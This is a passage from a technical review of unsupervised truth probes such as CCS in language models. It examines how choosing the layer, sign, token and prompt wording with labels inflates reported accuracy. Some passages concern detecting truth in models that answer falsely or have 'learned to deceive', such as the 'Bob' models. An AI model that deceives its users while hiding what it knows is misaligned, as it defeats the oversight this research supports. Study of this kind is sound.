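IRM beats plain training on Colored MNIST by nearly 12 points when the oracle is used to choose settings, but trails slightly when held-out images from the training domains are used instead. A paper that reported only the oracle row would present IRM as a large improvement, and a user who had to choose settings without the hidden domain would see almost none of it. This is a real case of the problem in the invented 32-layer example. It also shows that the average effect can be small even when the effect on a particular dataset is large.

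In few-shot learning, Perez and colleagues measured how close a prompt wording chosen using only five labelled examples comes to the best available wording. They tested 41 kinds of fact, such as where people were born, with about 12 wordings for each, on nine language models ranging from 82 million to 175 billion parameters. One of their two selection procedures, cross-validation, sets aside each example in turn and checks how well the model predicts it from the others. The chosen wordings closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between the average wording and the best. About a quarter of the time, the chosen wording scored around 13 points lower than one picked at random. Using 40 examples instead of five made no clear difference.

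Perez and colleagues next examined ADAPET, then the leading few-shot method on a benchmark of eight language tasks. Of 16 combinations of the stopping point and one other training setting, the best, chosen with validation labels, averaged 77.2. Choosing by cross-validation on the 32 training examples instead gave an average of 73.0, slightly below the 73.9 of a random pick. That would put ADAPET behind PET, an older method that scored 74.1, and they conclude that validation labels can give "the false appearance of progress". They suspect that PET's designers also looked at validation results, which would make the comparison a little unfair to ADAPET.

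Perez and colleagues expect selection to be even harder with no labels than with the few available in few-shot learning. CCS has an unsupervised loss that can guide selection, which a bare prompt lacks, so their pessimism may not fully apply to it.

### What researchers have said since

The closest parallel to truth-finding without labels is unsupervised domain adaptation, in which a researcher has, for example, labelled photographs and unlabelled drawings, and wants a classifier that works on the drawings. By definition, the drawings have no labels. *Parameter Reference Loss for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) already objected that tuning on the target labels, here those for the drawings, contradicts this definition and biases the reported accuracy.

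Musgrave and colleagues reviewed 49 papers published at leading conferences between 2015 and 2021. Official code was available for 35 of them, and in 33 of those the code used target labels, at least in part, to choose settings or stopping points. Six of the papers with code reported using a label-free selection method, but in five of them the code used target labels instead.

Musgrave and colleagues then retested algorithms from 20 papers with equal tuning. On one set of tasks, papers from 2021 had reported leads of up to 20.3 points over DANN, a standard older algorithm, but the largest lead in the retest was 7.9. These figures still come from selection with target labels. Switching to label-free selection generally reduced accuracy by more than the differences between algorithms. If the same holds for probes, how a researcher picks the layer may matter more than the choice between CCS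 and the PCA probe, which differ by only about a point.

Some researchers have since changed how they test. In *SKADA-Bench*, Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) split the data twice. They choose settings without target labels in an inner loop, then score the result in an outer loop on examples that played no part in the choice. They also run a version that chooses settings with target labels, only to measure how much performance drops without them, and they find a clear gap. CCS researchers could copy this design, and reporting both scores would show readers how much the selection labels contribute. The drop may be small for some methods, since *A Study of Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics for Practical and Automatic Domain Adaptation* (2023) found settings without target labels that beat manually tuned ones for four popular algorithms.

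Researchers in domain generalization have extended the principle to other kinds of label. Some methods claim to do well on every subgroup of the data without knowing which group each example belongs to. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that choosing these methods' settings by accuracy on the worst group counts as oracle selection, because it uses the group labels they claim not to need. The paper adds that nobody has yet settled how to choose settings properly.

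Some evidence also suggests that selection can work with fewer labels than Oliver and colleagues feared. *Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification* (2023) used validation sets of 235 to 600 images, no larger than its training sets, and could still tell some methods apart. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number further by using disagreements among the candidate models to pick the examples most likely to reveal the best model, which a person then labels. On 26 selection tasks, this procedure found a model within one point of the best more than half the time with fewer than 25 labels, and more than 80% of the time with fewer than 100.

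Kay and colleagues' method, applied to layers, might reduce the number of labels needed for a good choice to a couple of dozen. That would largely answer the objection for anyone who can label that many of their own questions. It would not help someone whose questions are beyond human ability, because the method requires a person who can answer exactly those questions on which the candidates disagree, and these may well be the hardest.

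### Showing that a direction exists before showing how to find it

Researchers who use selection labels can reasonably reply that early research first has to establish whether a label-free loss can lead to a truth direction at all, and that only then is it worth working out how a user would pick the layer. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept that incomplete algorithms can be useful "stepping-stones", provided that researchers say when they used an oracle, limit how often they consult it, and don't compare the result with baselines tuned without one. Similarly, *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) treats a score tuned on target labels as an upper bound on how well a method could do.

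A good CCS result at a layer chosen with labels shows that, at that layer, a loss without labels leads to the truth rather than to some other feature. This is surprising and worth publishing, even though supervised probes already show that a truth direction exists. In the 32-layer example, other researchers could then work on recognising the eight middle layers without labels. The researcher does have to rule out luck, for instance by putting random directions through the same search over layers and signs. The paper should also present 80% as an upper bound, because a user who has no labels for choosing the layer might get 79% or 63%.

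Selection labels can strengthen a negative result. If a method fails with the best layer and the best sign, a user who has to guess both is unlikely to do better. Canavan and colleagues' main findings are negative, so their choice of sign makes them more convincing. Their choice of layer helps less, because they picked the layer that was best on plain GSM8K, and another layer might have done better on the harder datasets.

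An upper bound is fair to report in the first paper on a method, but researchers could keep giving this reply however old the method became. In domain adaptation, researchers raised the objection in 2017, and four years later Musgrave and colleagues found that nearly all the published code used target labels to make its choices. In 2025 Kay and colleagues still described successful methods in that field as highly dependent on human-labelled validation sets. Burns and colleagues introduced CCS in 2022, and a paper that now recommends it for questions without known answers should also report the results a user would get by choosing the layer and the sign without labels.

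## Which end of the direction means "true"

A trained probe sorts questions into two groups, but the researcher has to decide which group has the answer "Yes". Choosing wrongly makes every correct answer incorrect.

### Why training leaves the sign open

To reverse a CCS probe, replace $\theta$ with $-\theta$ and $b$ with $-b$. Since $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$, every probability $p$ becomes $1-p$. The consistency loss stays the same:

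$$\left[(1-p^+) + (1-p^-) - 1\right]^2 = \left[p^+ + p^- - 1\right]^2.$$

Reversing a probe, so that each probability $p$ becomes $1 - p$, changes the confidence loss from $\min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$ to $(1 - \max\{p^+, p^-\})^2$. These are equal when the two probabilities add up to one, which the consistency loss encourages. A probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No" therefore has the same loss as its reversal, which gives 0.1 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No".

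When the probabilities don't add up to one, the losses differ a little. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 have a total loss of 0.05, while the reversed outputs, 0.1 and 0.8, have a loss of 0.02. The loss is lower for whichever version has probabilities that sum to less than one, but whether the sum is 1.1 or 0.9 has nothing to do with which text is true. Schouten and Bloem use a symmetric confidence loss, which squares the smallest of $p^+$, $p^-$, $1-p^+$ and $1-p^-$. With that loss, the symmetry is exact and both versions have a total loss of 0.02.

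Burns and colleagues start every run from a random direction, and each direction is as likely as its opposite. Because the loss is symmetric, opposite starts lead to opposite probes, so the probe is equally likely to end up with either sign. Training ten times and keeping the run with the lowest loss doesn't settle the sign, because the reversed probe would have the same loss.

The PCA probe has no random start, but it maximises $\sum_i (v^\top c_i)^2$, which is the same for $v$ and $-v$ because each term is squared. EleutherAI make the same point about VINC-S, whose solution is also an eigenvector and so has no natural sign. Software returns one of the two by some numerical convention.

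### What a coin flip costs, and what the better sign adds

Let $A$ be a probe's accuracy with the correct sign. With the wrong sign it is $1-A$, so a coin flip gives an expected accuracy of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}A + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-A) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

This holds whether the two groups match the truth 55% of the time or 99% of the time. Prompting doesn't have this problem, because the model outputs the word "Yes" or "No", which already has a meaning. The 71.2% for CCS and the 67.2% for calibrated prompting are therefore comparable only if the user has some way to find the sign of the CCS direction.

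Keeping the higher of the two test accuracies, as Burns and colleagues do, raises the score even of a probe that has learned nothing. On $n$ questions, such a probe's measured accuracy $\hat{a}$ scatters around 0.5 with a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. Taking the better sign turns every shortfall into an equal excess, so the expected score is

$$0.5 + E\left|\hat{a} - 0.5\right| = 0.5 + \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.5 + \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

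With the better sign, a useless probe's accuracy averages 52% on 400 questions and 52.8% on COPA, the one dataset with only 200 test questions. Averaging over ten datasets doesn't bring the figure back to 50%, because each dataset gets its own better sign before the averaging. The probe's AUROC rises above chance in the same way, averaging about 0.523 on 200 true and 200 false items.

Choosing the better sign barely inflates the accuracy of a probe that works. With a true accuracy of 55% and 400 questions, it adds about 0.04 percentage points, because the wrong sign rarely scores higher. This inflation therefore explains very little of the CCS paper's average accuracy of 71.2%, although it can make a failure on a particular dataset look like a weak success.

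The better sign can add much more than two points to a random direction. Suppose half of all random directions separate true from false with 60% accuracy, and the other half, their opposites, with 40%. A random direction then has an expected accuracy of 50%, but every one of them scores 60% once the researcher picks its better sign. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, which tests CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, warns that random probes score above 50%. A fair test of CCS therefore compares it with random directions that also get their better sign. Canavan and colleagues include a random probe among their baselines and choose its sign by the same rule as for CCS.

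### How many labels it takes

A user who has a few labelled questions can choose the sign that gets more of them right. With an odd number $m$ of randomly chosen questions, the chance of choosing the wrong sign is the chance that a probe of accuracy $A$ gets fewer than half of them right:

$$w = \sum_{k=0}^{(m-1)/2} \binom{m}{k} A^k (1-A)^{m-k}.$$

| Accuracy with the correct sign | 1 label | 5 labels | 11 labels | 101 labels |
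|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 41% | 37% | 16% |
| 60% | 40% | 32% | 25% | 2% |
| 70% | 30% | 16% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 20% | 6% | 1% | under 0.1% |

The expected accuracy after this step is $A - w(2A-1)$. For a 70% probe, it is 58% with one label, 63% with five and 67% with 11. Even with 11 labels, that is three points below the accuracy a paper would report by choosing the sign on 400 test labels, and CCS leads calibrated prompting by only four points. Each of these figures is an average of two outcomes, since the user gets 70% accuracy most of the time and 30% the rest.

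Finding which end of the direction means "true" takes far more labels when the probe is weak. Getting the sign right 95% of the time takes about 15 labels for a probe with 70% accuracy and about 270 for one with 55% accuracy. Someone with 270 labels could train a supervised probe on them instead.

### One sign for every task, or a new one for each test set

The number of signs a researcher has to choose depends on the number of separate probes. In their main experiment, Burns and colleagues train a probe for each of ten datasets on each of six models. Each probe has its own random start, so they need at least 60 signs. They also train one probe per model on all ten datasets together, which would need only six signs. But they describe taking the better of the two accuracies for "a given test set", so even a shared probe could get a new sign on each dataset.

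A user needs fewer labels when tasks share a sign. With 11 labels for each of ten tasks, a user with a 70%-accurate probe will get all ten signs right only about 44% of the time. If the tasks share one sign, the user can pool the 110 labels and will almost never get it wrong.

Requiring one sign for all datasets is also a harder test, because a probe passes only if the same end of the direction means "true" in every dataset. Suppose a probe separates true from false statements with 70% accuracy in each of ten datasets, but its first group is mostly true in five of them and mostly false in the other five. Choosing the sign separately for each dataset gives an average accuracy of 70%, while using a single sign gives 50%. The probe splits each dataset usefully, but it is not a truth detector, because a user applying it to a new task could not tell which group was mostly true.

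Schouten and Bloem found two directions in Llama-2-7b using statements that place a city in the right or wrong country, with and without the word "not". The main direction separates true statements from false ones. The second separates statements by whether they would be true with any "not" removed, so "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" fall on the same side.

A probe along the second direction would classify the plain statements correctly and get the negated ones backwards. A researcher who tested the two kinds of statement separately, choosing the sign anew for each, would find high accuracy on both. Using one sign for both would reveal the problem, because accuracy would be close to 50%.

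### How researchers choose the sign in practice

Most of the published methods use labels to choose the sign. Burns and colleagues use the test set's labels. EleutherAI chooses the sign of the PCA probe by its accuracy on the training set, and the sign of VINC-S by its AUROC on a set of labelled examples. EleutherAI's approach still requires labels, but it keeps the choice of sign separate from the scoring, so a useless probe can score below 50%.

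Canavan and colleagues choose the sign that maximises AUROC for their unsupervised probes. They do the same for supervised probes trained on examples from only one class, so that they can compare these with random probes. Even true labels don't always determine the sign, because a training set of only correct examples doesn't show which direction means "incorrect".

They also combine up to 256 random probes or principal components into ensembles, whose members need a common orientation. In one version, they add members one at a time. They keep a new member's sign if the member agrees with the existing ensemble on more than half of the training examples, and reverse it otherwise. This uses no labels, but it only makes the members agree with one another. Reversing the first member would reverse the whole ensemble, so the ensemble's overall sign still has to be chosen.

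Schouten and Bloem's results imply that they also used some rule to choose the sign. Thirty random starts on a dataset of simple comparisons all gave about 100% accuracy, which couldn't happen if the sign were left to chance. They can't have picked the sign with the better test accuracy, because that would never give less than 50%, and they report accuracies as low as 45%. Choosing the sign with labelled training examples would fit both results.

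The Platt scaling that Laurito and colleagues use in *CCS-Lib* to avoid the sign ambiguity adds a scale $a$ and an offset $c$ to the probe:

$$p(x) = \sigma\left(a\,\theta^\top\tilde{\phi}(x) + c\right).$$

Fitting the scaling parameters $a$ and $c$ to a symmetric unsupervised loss only moves the ambiguity from $\theta$ to $a$, because $(a, c)$ and $(-a, -c)$ give the same loss. The original loss, as shown above, breaks this tie only by something unrelated to truth. So if the scaling does resolve the ambiguity, it must use labels or other outside information about which texts are true.

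### Using "and" to find the sign

Burns and colleagues propose a way to find the sign from logic alone. Suppose a probe puts "Cats are mammals" in one group and "Spiders are insects" in the other. If the groups separate true statements from false ones, exactly one of these two is true, so "Cats are mammals and spiders are insects" must be false. Whichever group the probe puts this compound sentence in is therefore the false one. Joining the statements with "or" gives a sentence that must be true, which provides a second check.

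This works because the logic of "and" changes when true and false trade places, while the logic of "not" doesn't. "The negation of a true statement is false" becomes "the negation of a false statement is true", which is equally correct. But "a true statement and a false one make a false conjunction" becomes "a false statement and a true one make a true conjunction", which is wrong. (It would be right for "or".) In terms of probabilities, a conjunction can't be more likely than either of its parts:

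$$p(x \wedge x') \leq \min\{p(x),\, p(x')\}.$$

A conjunction cannot be more probable than either of its parts. If a probe satisfies this rule, its reversal gives the conjunction a probability at least as high as that of either part. The reversal therefore breaks the rule, unless all three probabilities are equal.

If the probe is imperfect, one conjunction isn't enough to determine the sign reliably. Suppose half of the simple statements are true, and the probe is right 70% of the time on simple and compound sentences alike, with independent errors. Two statements from different groups then have opposite truth values only 58% of the time, since the probe may have misplaced one of them. Their conjunction is still false 79% of the time, because it is also false when both parts are false. The probe puts the conjunction in the false group about 62% of the time. A majority vote over 11 conjunctions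 would give the wrong sign about 21% of the time, and one over 101 would do so about 1% of the time. The conjunctions need no labels, so a user can write as many as they like.

Most of this information comes from the word "and" rather than from the probe's original split. If the user joined statements at random, the conjunctions would be false 75% of the time, and the probe would put 60% of them in the false group.

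The calculation assumes that a probe trained on simple sentences works on compound ones. A probe that responds partly to length, or to the word "and", might put every conjunction in the same group whether or not it is true. A thousand conjunctions would then provide no more evidence than one, and the user could be very confident in a sign determined by sentence length. Testing the "or" versions as well would expose a probe that responds to length, because it would put them in the same group as the "and" versions.

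The evidence on whether probes extend to compound sentences is mixed. *CCS on compound sentences*, which reports about 500 evaluations, found that on Llama 2 70B, probes trained on simple sentences were unlikely to keep their performance on compound ones, and vice versa. Probes showed some transfer on the newer Llama 3 70B. If that improvement continues, the conjunction method should work better on current models than on the ones Burns and colleagues used.

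Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised. This is the only experiment on the method found for this report, and the paper's abstract doesn't give a success rate.

### How subtracting the mean can erase the answer

The conjunction method has another difficulty, which comes from the step that removes the "Yes"/"No" difference. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes that difference as the most salient one between the halves of a contrast pair. To see what else subtracting the mean can remove, write the activations of a pair as

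$$\phi(x_i^+) = u_i + a^+ + t_i\tau, \qquad \phi(x_i^-) = u_i + a^- - t_i\tau.$$

Here $u_i$ is the content of the question, $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the effects of the words "Yes" and "No", and $\tau$ is the truth direction. The number $t_i$ is $+1$ if "Yes" is the correct answer and $-1$ if it isn't. Subtracting the mean of the "Yes" texts leaves

$$\tilde{\phi}(x_i^+) = (u_i - \bar{u}) + (t_i - \bar{t})\tau,$$

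where a bar denotes an average over questions. In a balanced dataset $\bar{t}$ is zero and the truth signal survives. But if every question asks about a false conjunction, then $t_i = \bar{t} = -1$ and the signal disappears. Every "Yes" text in the set is false, so the mean of the "Yes" texts contains falsehood along with the word "Yes".

Canavan and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict this. CCS and PCA probes trained only on incorrect solutions to GSM8K problems did about as well as probes trained on a balanced set, or better. They call this surprising, for the reason just given. Probes trained only on correct solutions did much worse. Perhaps the model represents some errors as more clearly false than others. If so, subtracting the average from the incorrect solutions would still leave some variation along the truth direction for a probe to find.

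Even so, this wouldn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Canavan and colleagues chose the sign with labels, so their result shows only that a probe can still separate correct solutions from incorrect ones. The conjunction method requires the conjunctions to lean, on average, towards one group. If the user subtracts the conjunctions' own means, their average score is exactly zero along every direction, so they can't lean towards either group.

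The user can avoid this by subtracting the means of the original, balanced questions instead. Any difference between compound and simple sentences that affects the "Yes" and "No" versions equally cancels when the user compares the two versions. Mixing "and" sentences with "or" sentences would also restore the balance, but every true sentence would then contain "or" and every false one "and", so a probe might pick up on those words.

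### Asking the model

A user could also take the sign from the model's own answers. The model answers each question in the ordinary way, and the user picks the sign under which the probe agrees with more of those answers. If the probe has accuracy $A$, the model's answers have accuracy $B$, and their errors are independent, the two agree on a share

$$AB + (1-A)(1-B)$$

of the questions. This is above one half whenever both are better than chance, so the model's answers can be much worse than the probe's and still reveal the sign. Burns and colleagues didn't test this, because they wanted a method that uses no model outputs, but their average accuracies give a rough idea of how well it would work on 400 questions.

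| Model | CCS | Calibrated prompting | Expected agreement | Chance of the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 62.1% | 64.3% | 53.5% | 8% |
| DeBERTa | 78.5% | 76.3% | 65.0% | under 0.1% |
| GPT-J | 61.7% | 56.0% | 51.4% | 29% |
| T5 | 71.5% | 58.8% | 53.8% | 6% |
| UnifiedQA | 82.1% | 80.4% | 69.5% | under 0.1% |

The true error rates will vary across datasets, and will be lower if the probe and the model tend to make the same mistakes, since that raises their agreement. The method should work even in the CCS paper's example where Burns and colleagues gave product reviews to a version of DeBERTa in a format that made its outputs unreliable. CCS reached 93.7% accuracy and calibrated prompting 71.6%, which implies about 69% agreement, easily enough to choose the sign. The method should also work when absurd answers are placed before UnifiedQA's questions, as they were in the same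 paper, since the model's accuracy fell only to 70.9%.

This procedure uses no ground-truth labels, so it can be part of a label-free protocol. Labels did help train some of these models to answer. The outputs of RoBERTa and DeBERTa, for instance, rely on finetuning with a labelled textual inference dataset. But a user who takes the model as given needs no additional labels.

The procedure fails when most of the model's answers are wrong, which is when finding the truth matters most. Suppose a model's answers on some subject are only 30% accurate, because it repeats a popular misconception or has learned to deceive. A probe with 80% accuracy will agree with only 38% of those answers, so the user will reverse its sign and end up with 20% accuracy. It would be safer to choose the sign using subjects on which the model has no reason to give false answers, provided the same sign is correct for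 the subject being tested.

### Obvious truths and borrowed signs

The most natural remedy is to test the probe on a few questions that anyone can answer, like "Are cats mammals?" If the probe gets such questions right 95% of the time, a majority vote over three of them will pick the wrong sign less than 1% of the time. Some of the test questions should have the answer "No", and all of them should be centred using the means of the original questions, since ten obvious truths centred on their own mean would have the same problem as the conjunctions.

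The answers to obvious questions are selection labels and belong in the label budget, even if they were easy to get. But they don't come from the target task, so a method that uses them can still follow a label-free protocol for that task. The same is true when a researcher uses labels from one dataset to choose the direction's sign and then keeps that sign for another dataset.

Canavan and colleagues also use easy labels this way in another version of their ensembles. They measure each member's AUROC on an easy labelled dataset and weight the member in proportion to $e^{(\text{AUROC}-0.5)/0.1}$. A member with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 3,000 times the weight of one with 0.1, so members that point the wrong way contribute very little. The weights determine the ensemble's sign without labels from the hard task.

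All of these remedies need the sign to stay the same between the easy questions and the hard ones. Results on the "Bob" models of Mallen and Belrose give some evidence that it does. EleutherAI report AUROCs above 0.5 on these models for the PCA probe and VINC-S when the probes move from truthful to untruthful contexts. If EleutherAI chose the sign using labelled examples only from the truthful contexts, these scores also show that the sign usually carries over. The city statements show how the sign could fail to carry over, for example if the easy questions are all plain statements and the hard ones contain negations.

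The CCS probes trained on Amazon reviews, which averaged 71.8% across datasets, could have tested this on ordinary models. If Burns and colleagues applied their usual rule here, they scored each test set with whichever sign gave the higher accuracy, so the average shows that the direction carries over but not that the sign does. Rescoring the same predictions with the sign fixed on Amazon would show whether the sign carries over too. If it were reversed on one in ten datasets, and accuracy on those was typical, the average would fall to 67.4%, almost exactly what calibrated prompting achieves.

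## How much depends on the choice of layer, token and prompt

A few easy questions can often settle the sign, which has only two options. A user also has to choose a layer, a token and the wording of the question. These choices have many more options, which differ by degrees, so a few labels won't reliably find the best one. How much that matters depends on how much accuracy varies between options.

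### The two halves of UnifiedQA

Burns and colleagues tested whether CCS merely picks up the answer a model is about to give. If it did, it should work best on the last layer, right before the output. They trained CCS probes on every second layer of their six models, in both the encoder and the decoder where a model has both, and averaged the accuracy over datasets. In T5 and UnifiedQA, the middle layers gave better results than the last, which is evidence against that explanation.

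The misleading-prefix experiment on UnifiedQA measures the effect of one such choice. The table gives accuracy in percent, with and without the prefix of absurd answers before each question.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Absurd answers in front | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS on the encoder | 82.1 | 83.8 | +1.7 |
| CCS on the decoder | 81.0 | 73.5 | −7.5 |
| Calibrated prompting | 80.4 | 70.9 | −9.5 |
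| Supervised ceiling | 89.8 | 90.1 | +0.3 |

The two halves are about a point apart on ordinary prompts, but 10 points apart when the prompt begins with the absurd answers. A researcher who compared them only on ordinary prompts could reasonably have decided that the choice didn't matter. Burns and colleagues chose the encoder without using labels.

A prefix of correct answers had a similar effect, so the odd format may be the cause, rather than the decoder following the falsehoods while the encoder still represents the truth. Burns and colleagues also looked at the words UnifiedQA considered most probable after a film review. Without the prefix, the top two were "positive" and "negative". With it, most of the top words had nothing to do with sentiment, and many were numbers, like several of the answers in the prefix. They take this as some evidence that the model imitates its context, but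 a model that failed to identify what kind of answer was wanted would give similar results.

The comparison changes the input format as well as where the probe reads. To read the encoder, Burns and colleagues give it the question and answer together and pass the decoder an empty string. To read the decoder, they give the question to the encoder and the answer to the decoder. Some of the 10 points may come from this difference.

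Whatever the cause, the best place to read activations depended on the prompt. Using labels to validate the decoder on ordinary prompts would not have revealed the 7.5-point drop.

### Layer curves on other models

Wen and colleagues ran CCS on Llama 3 models as a baseline for ICM and found that its accuracy varied significantly by layer. For each benchmark, they report the best layer with the better of its two signs, so the CCS figures are best cases. In Alpaca, the third benchmark, the task is to judge which of two chatbot replies is more helpful and harmless. The zero-shot figures are their rough values for Llama models before any chat training.

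| Benchmark | Zero-shot prompting | CCS, best layer and sign | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48 | 67.0 | 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 63.0 | 90.9 |
| Alpaca | 50 | 53.0 | 68.0 |

Choosing the layer with labels favours CCS here, which makes ICM's lead over it more convincing. CCS could have done no better at a layer chosen without labels.

The figures overstate what CCS can do for a user, though. Alpaca has 933 test questions. If every layer's probe were no better than chance and the layers erred independently, picking the best layer and sign would still give about 54% on a balanced test of that size, whether the model had 32 layers or 80. If the layers all erred together, it would give about 51%. So the 53.0% on Alpaca is compatible with CCS having found nothing. On TruthfulQA, CCS leads prompting by only three points, and luck in the choice of layer could account for much of that. Only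 the GSM8K result is clearly better than both chance and prompting.

Farquhar and colleagues found much less variation. They used layer 30 of Chinchilla's 80 and, after trying others, judged their results "not that sensitive to layer". The tasks may explain the difference. Their datasets covered film reviews, questions about a passage, and the topics of short texts, and a model may represent the answers to such questions across much of its depth. Checking a multi-step mathematics solution is harder, and the model may represent the result in fewer layers.

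Farquhar and colleagues also added a line to each film review giving the opinion of a character called Alice, which they set to positive or negative at random. At every layer tested, the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, so using labels to choose a better layer would not have fixed the failure.

In later experiments, Canavan and colleagues chose a layer using plain GSM8K and then added a professor's opinion to the prompt. Most methods lost more than 10 points. The UnifiedQA result suggests that using another layer might have prevented this drop, but the Chinchilla result suggests that no layer would have. Training probes at every layer on both versions of the prompt would show which is true for Llama.

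### Rules for choosing the layer

Most rules for choosing a layer need labels. The most carefully specified is the "earliest informative layer", which Mallen and Belrose proposed and EleutherAI later used for VINC-S. With $A_\ell$ for the AUROC of the probe at layer $\ell$ on held-out labelled questions, the rule picks

$$\ell^* = \min\left\{\ell : A_\ell - 0.5 \geq 0.95\left(\max_k A_k - 0.5\right)\right\}.$$

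Subtracting 0.5 shows how far each layer's score is above chance. Choosing the earliest layer that comes close to the peak, rather than the peak itself, favours layers further from the output. This makes sense for the "Bob" models, which give false answers in some contexts, because layers near the output are the most likely to carry the false answer.

The rule's labels come from easy questions in contexts where the model answers truthfully, while the real test uses harder questions in contexts where it doesn't. The choice of layer therefore uses no labels from the target task and meets the standard of a label-free protocol there, provided that a layer that works well in the first setting also works well in the second.

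Choosing a layer by its validation AUROC takes a fair number of labels. With 200 true and 200 false validation items, an AUROC of 0.88 has a standard error of about 0.017, nearly as large as its 0.02 gap from a peak of 0.90. With 20 of each, the standard error is about 0.056. Probes scored on the same questions tend to make errors on the same items, so the ranking of layers is more stable than these figures imply, but a user with 40 labels could still choose a layer several away from the intended one.

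EleutherAI's results show what choosing a layer with labels can hide. At the earliest informative layer, nearly every version of their method worked well as long as it rewarded high variance. They then averaged over all layers, which gives the result a user could expect from picking a layer at random (with labels still setting the sign). The best versions averaged an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for a supervised direction from the average false example to the average true one and 0.611 for their form of the PCA probe. Across all layers, performance was hurt by the term that rewards a statement and its negation for being far apart, which expresses the original idea behind CCS. A paper that reported only the layer chosen with labels would not have shown this.

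Canavan and colleagues used the layer where CCS performed best on plain GSM8K for all their probes. This favours CCS in comparisons between probes, since the PCA probe or a supervised probe might perform best at a different layer.

All these rules assume that one layer suits a whole dataset. *MechELK* (2026), a method for extracting a model's knowledge from its internals, finds that knowledge mostly in layers 12 to 20 of 32, with a peak at layer 16. It fails on 8.6% of cases. Its error analysis attributes 42% of those failures to knowledge spread over several layers with no dominant one, which causes the layer-selection step to miss the best location. These failures are only about 3.6% of all cases, but better labels for choosing a single layer wouldn't prevent them.

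A user could also skip selection and read the middle layer by convention. The peak in *MechELK* and the T5 and UnifiedQA curves make this look reasonable, and it would need no labels on the new task, though the convention would still rest on other people's labelled experiments. Researchers can check how safe it is by reporting results at fixed depths. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* reports them at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through the network and at the last layer, so readers can see how much the results vary instead of seeing only the best one.

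### Which token to read

Nearly everyone uses the vector at the last token. In a model like Chinchilla or Llama, each token's vector depends only on the text up to that point, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text.

Contrast pairs limit the choice of token, because the two halves of a pair are identical until the answer appears. At the end of "Are cats mammals?", before "Yes" or "No", their vectors are the same, so the difference between them is zero. A contrast method therefore has to use vectors from the answer or later, while a supervised probe can also use the end of the question. EleutherAI note that this put VINC-S at a disadvantage, because finetuning of the "Bob" models had involved the last token of the prompt and not the answer token that their contrast pairs use. They don't estimate the size of the disadvantage.

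The DeBERTa test in which CCS scored 93.7% also put the answer before the review, though Burns and colleagues still read the last token. With the usual prompts, CCS scored about 94%. They had also left out the finetuning that DeBERTa had in the main experiments, so accuracy stayed high despite two changes. But sentiment is an easy task, and each token in DeBERTa can draw on the text both before and after it. The result may not hold for models in which each token can draw only on earlier text.

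Another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, designed for a different purpose, shows how much the token can matter for those models. They took film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative" and added a full stop and either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods were highly accurate without the added word, but their accuracy fell to 50% with it. The PCA probe sorted the reviews by the added word, and many of the CCS probes did so perfectly.

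All of these probes read the last token, which came from the added word, "Banana" or "Shed". Chinchilla processes text from left to right, so the added word can't affect its activations at the answer, "positive" or "negative", which comes a few tokens earlier. A probe that read the answer token would have kept its original accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues' result still shows that these methods pick up whatever is most prominent in the activations they are given.

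This suggests a rule that needs no labels, reading the first token by which the model has seen both the question and the answer. The rule would have avoided "Banana", but it would not have helped with Alice's opinion, which comes before the answer, so every position a contrast method can use may encode it.

### How to word the question

The low standard deviation of CCS across wordings (3.2 points, against 6.1 for calibrated prompting) slightly understates the variation a user would see. Burns and colleagues trained each probe on all the wordings of a dataset together and then tested it on each one, whereas a user with a single wording would train on that one alone.

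The same two figures can be used to estimate roughly what labels could add. On average, the best of nine draws from a bell curve lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. A researcher who used labels to pick the best wording for each dataset would therefore gain about 4.8 points with CCS and about 9.1 with calibrated prompting. This would raise CCS from 71.2% and calibrated prompting from 67.2% to about 76% each. Some of the gain would be luck, and real wordings needn't follow a bell curve. Still, it appears that CCS would lose its 4-point lead if both methods used their best wordings, so anyone with enough labels to choose a wording might do as well with calibrated prompting as with CCS.

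In their small-data experiment, Burns and colleagues trained CCS on as few as one contrast pair, repeating each draw 32 times. They report that CCS can sometimes do well after training on just one pair, though with high variance across datasets. The pairs were unlabeled, but the researchers chose their wording by zero-shot accuracy, which requires labels. The advantage this gave CCS may be small, since the wording that suits prompting isn't necessarily the one that suits CCS. They could have measured it by also training on a randomly chosen wording.

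Farquhar and colleagues tested wording directly, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to tempt models into repeating common misconceptions. They paired each question with a true or false answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and tried three wordings on Chinchilla:

- The default wording gave only the question, the answer and the request for a verdict.
- The "literal" wording began with an instruction to take the question literally, research it carefully and avoid common myths.
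- The "professor" wording gave the same instruction but presented it as addressed to a Professor Smith.

They trained 50 probes per method from different random starts. Accuracy was poor with the default prompt wording and better with the other two, especially for the PCA probe and k-means, a standard clustering method. The differences were less systematic on two versions of T5, one of which scored close to chance with most combinations.

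"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" argues that a method that detected knowledge would give the same results whether or not the prompt asks for a literal reading. This may not follow, because Burns and colleagues say that CCS works only if the model "actively evaluates the truth" of its input, and an instruction to avoid common myths might well make it do so. If so, the better wording changes what the model computes, and the probe's results should change too.

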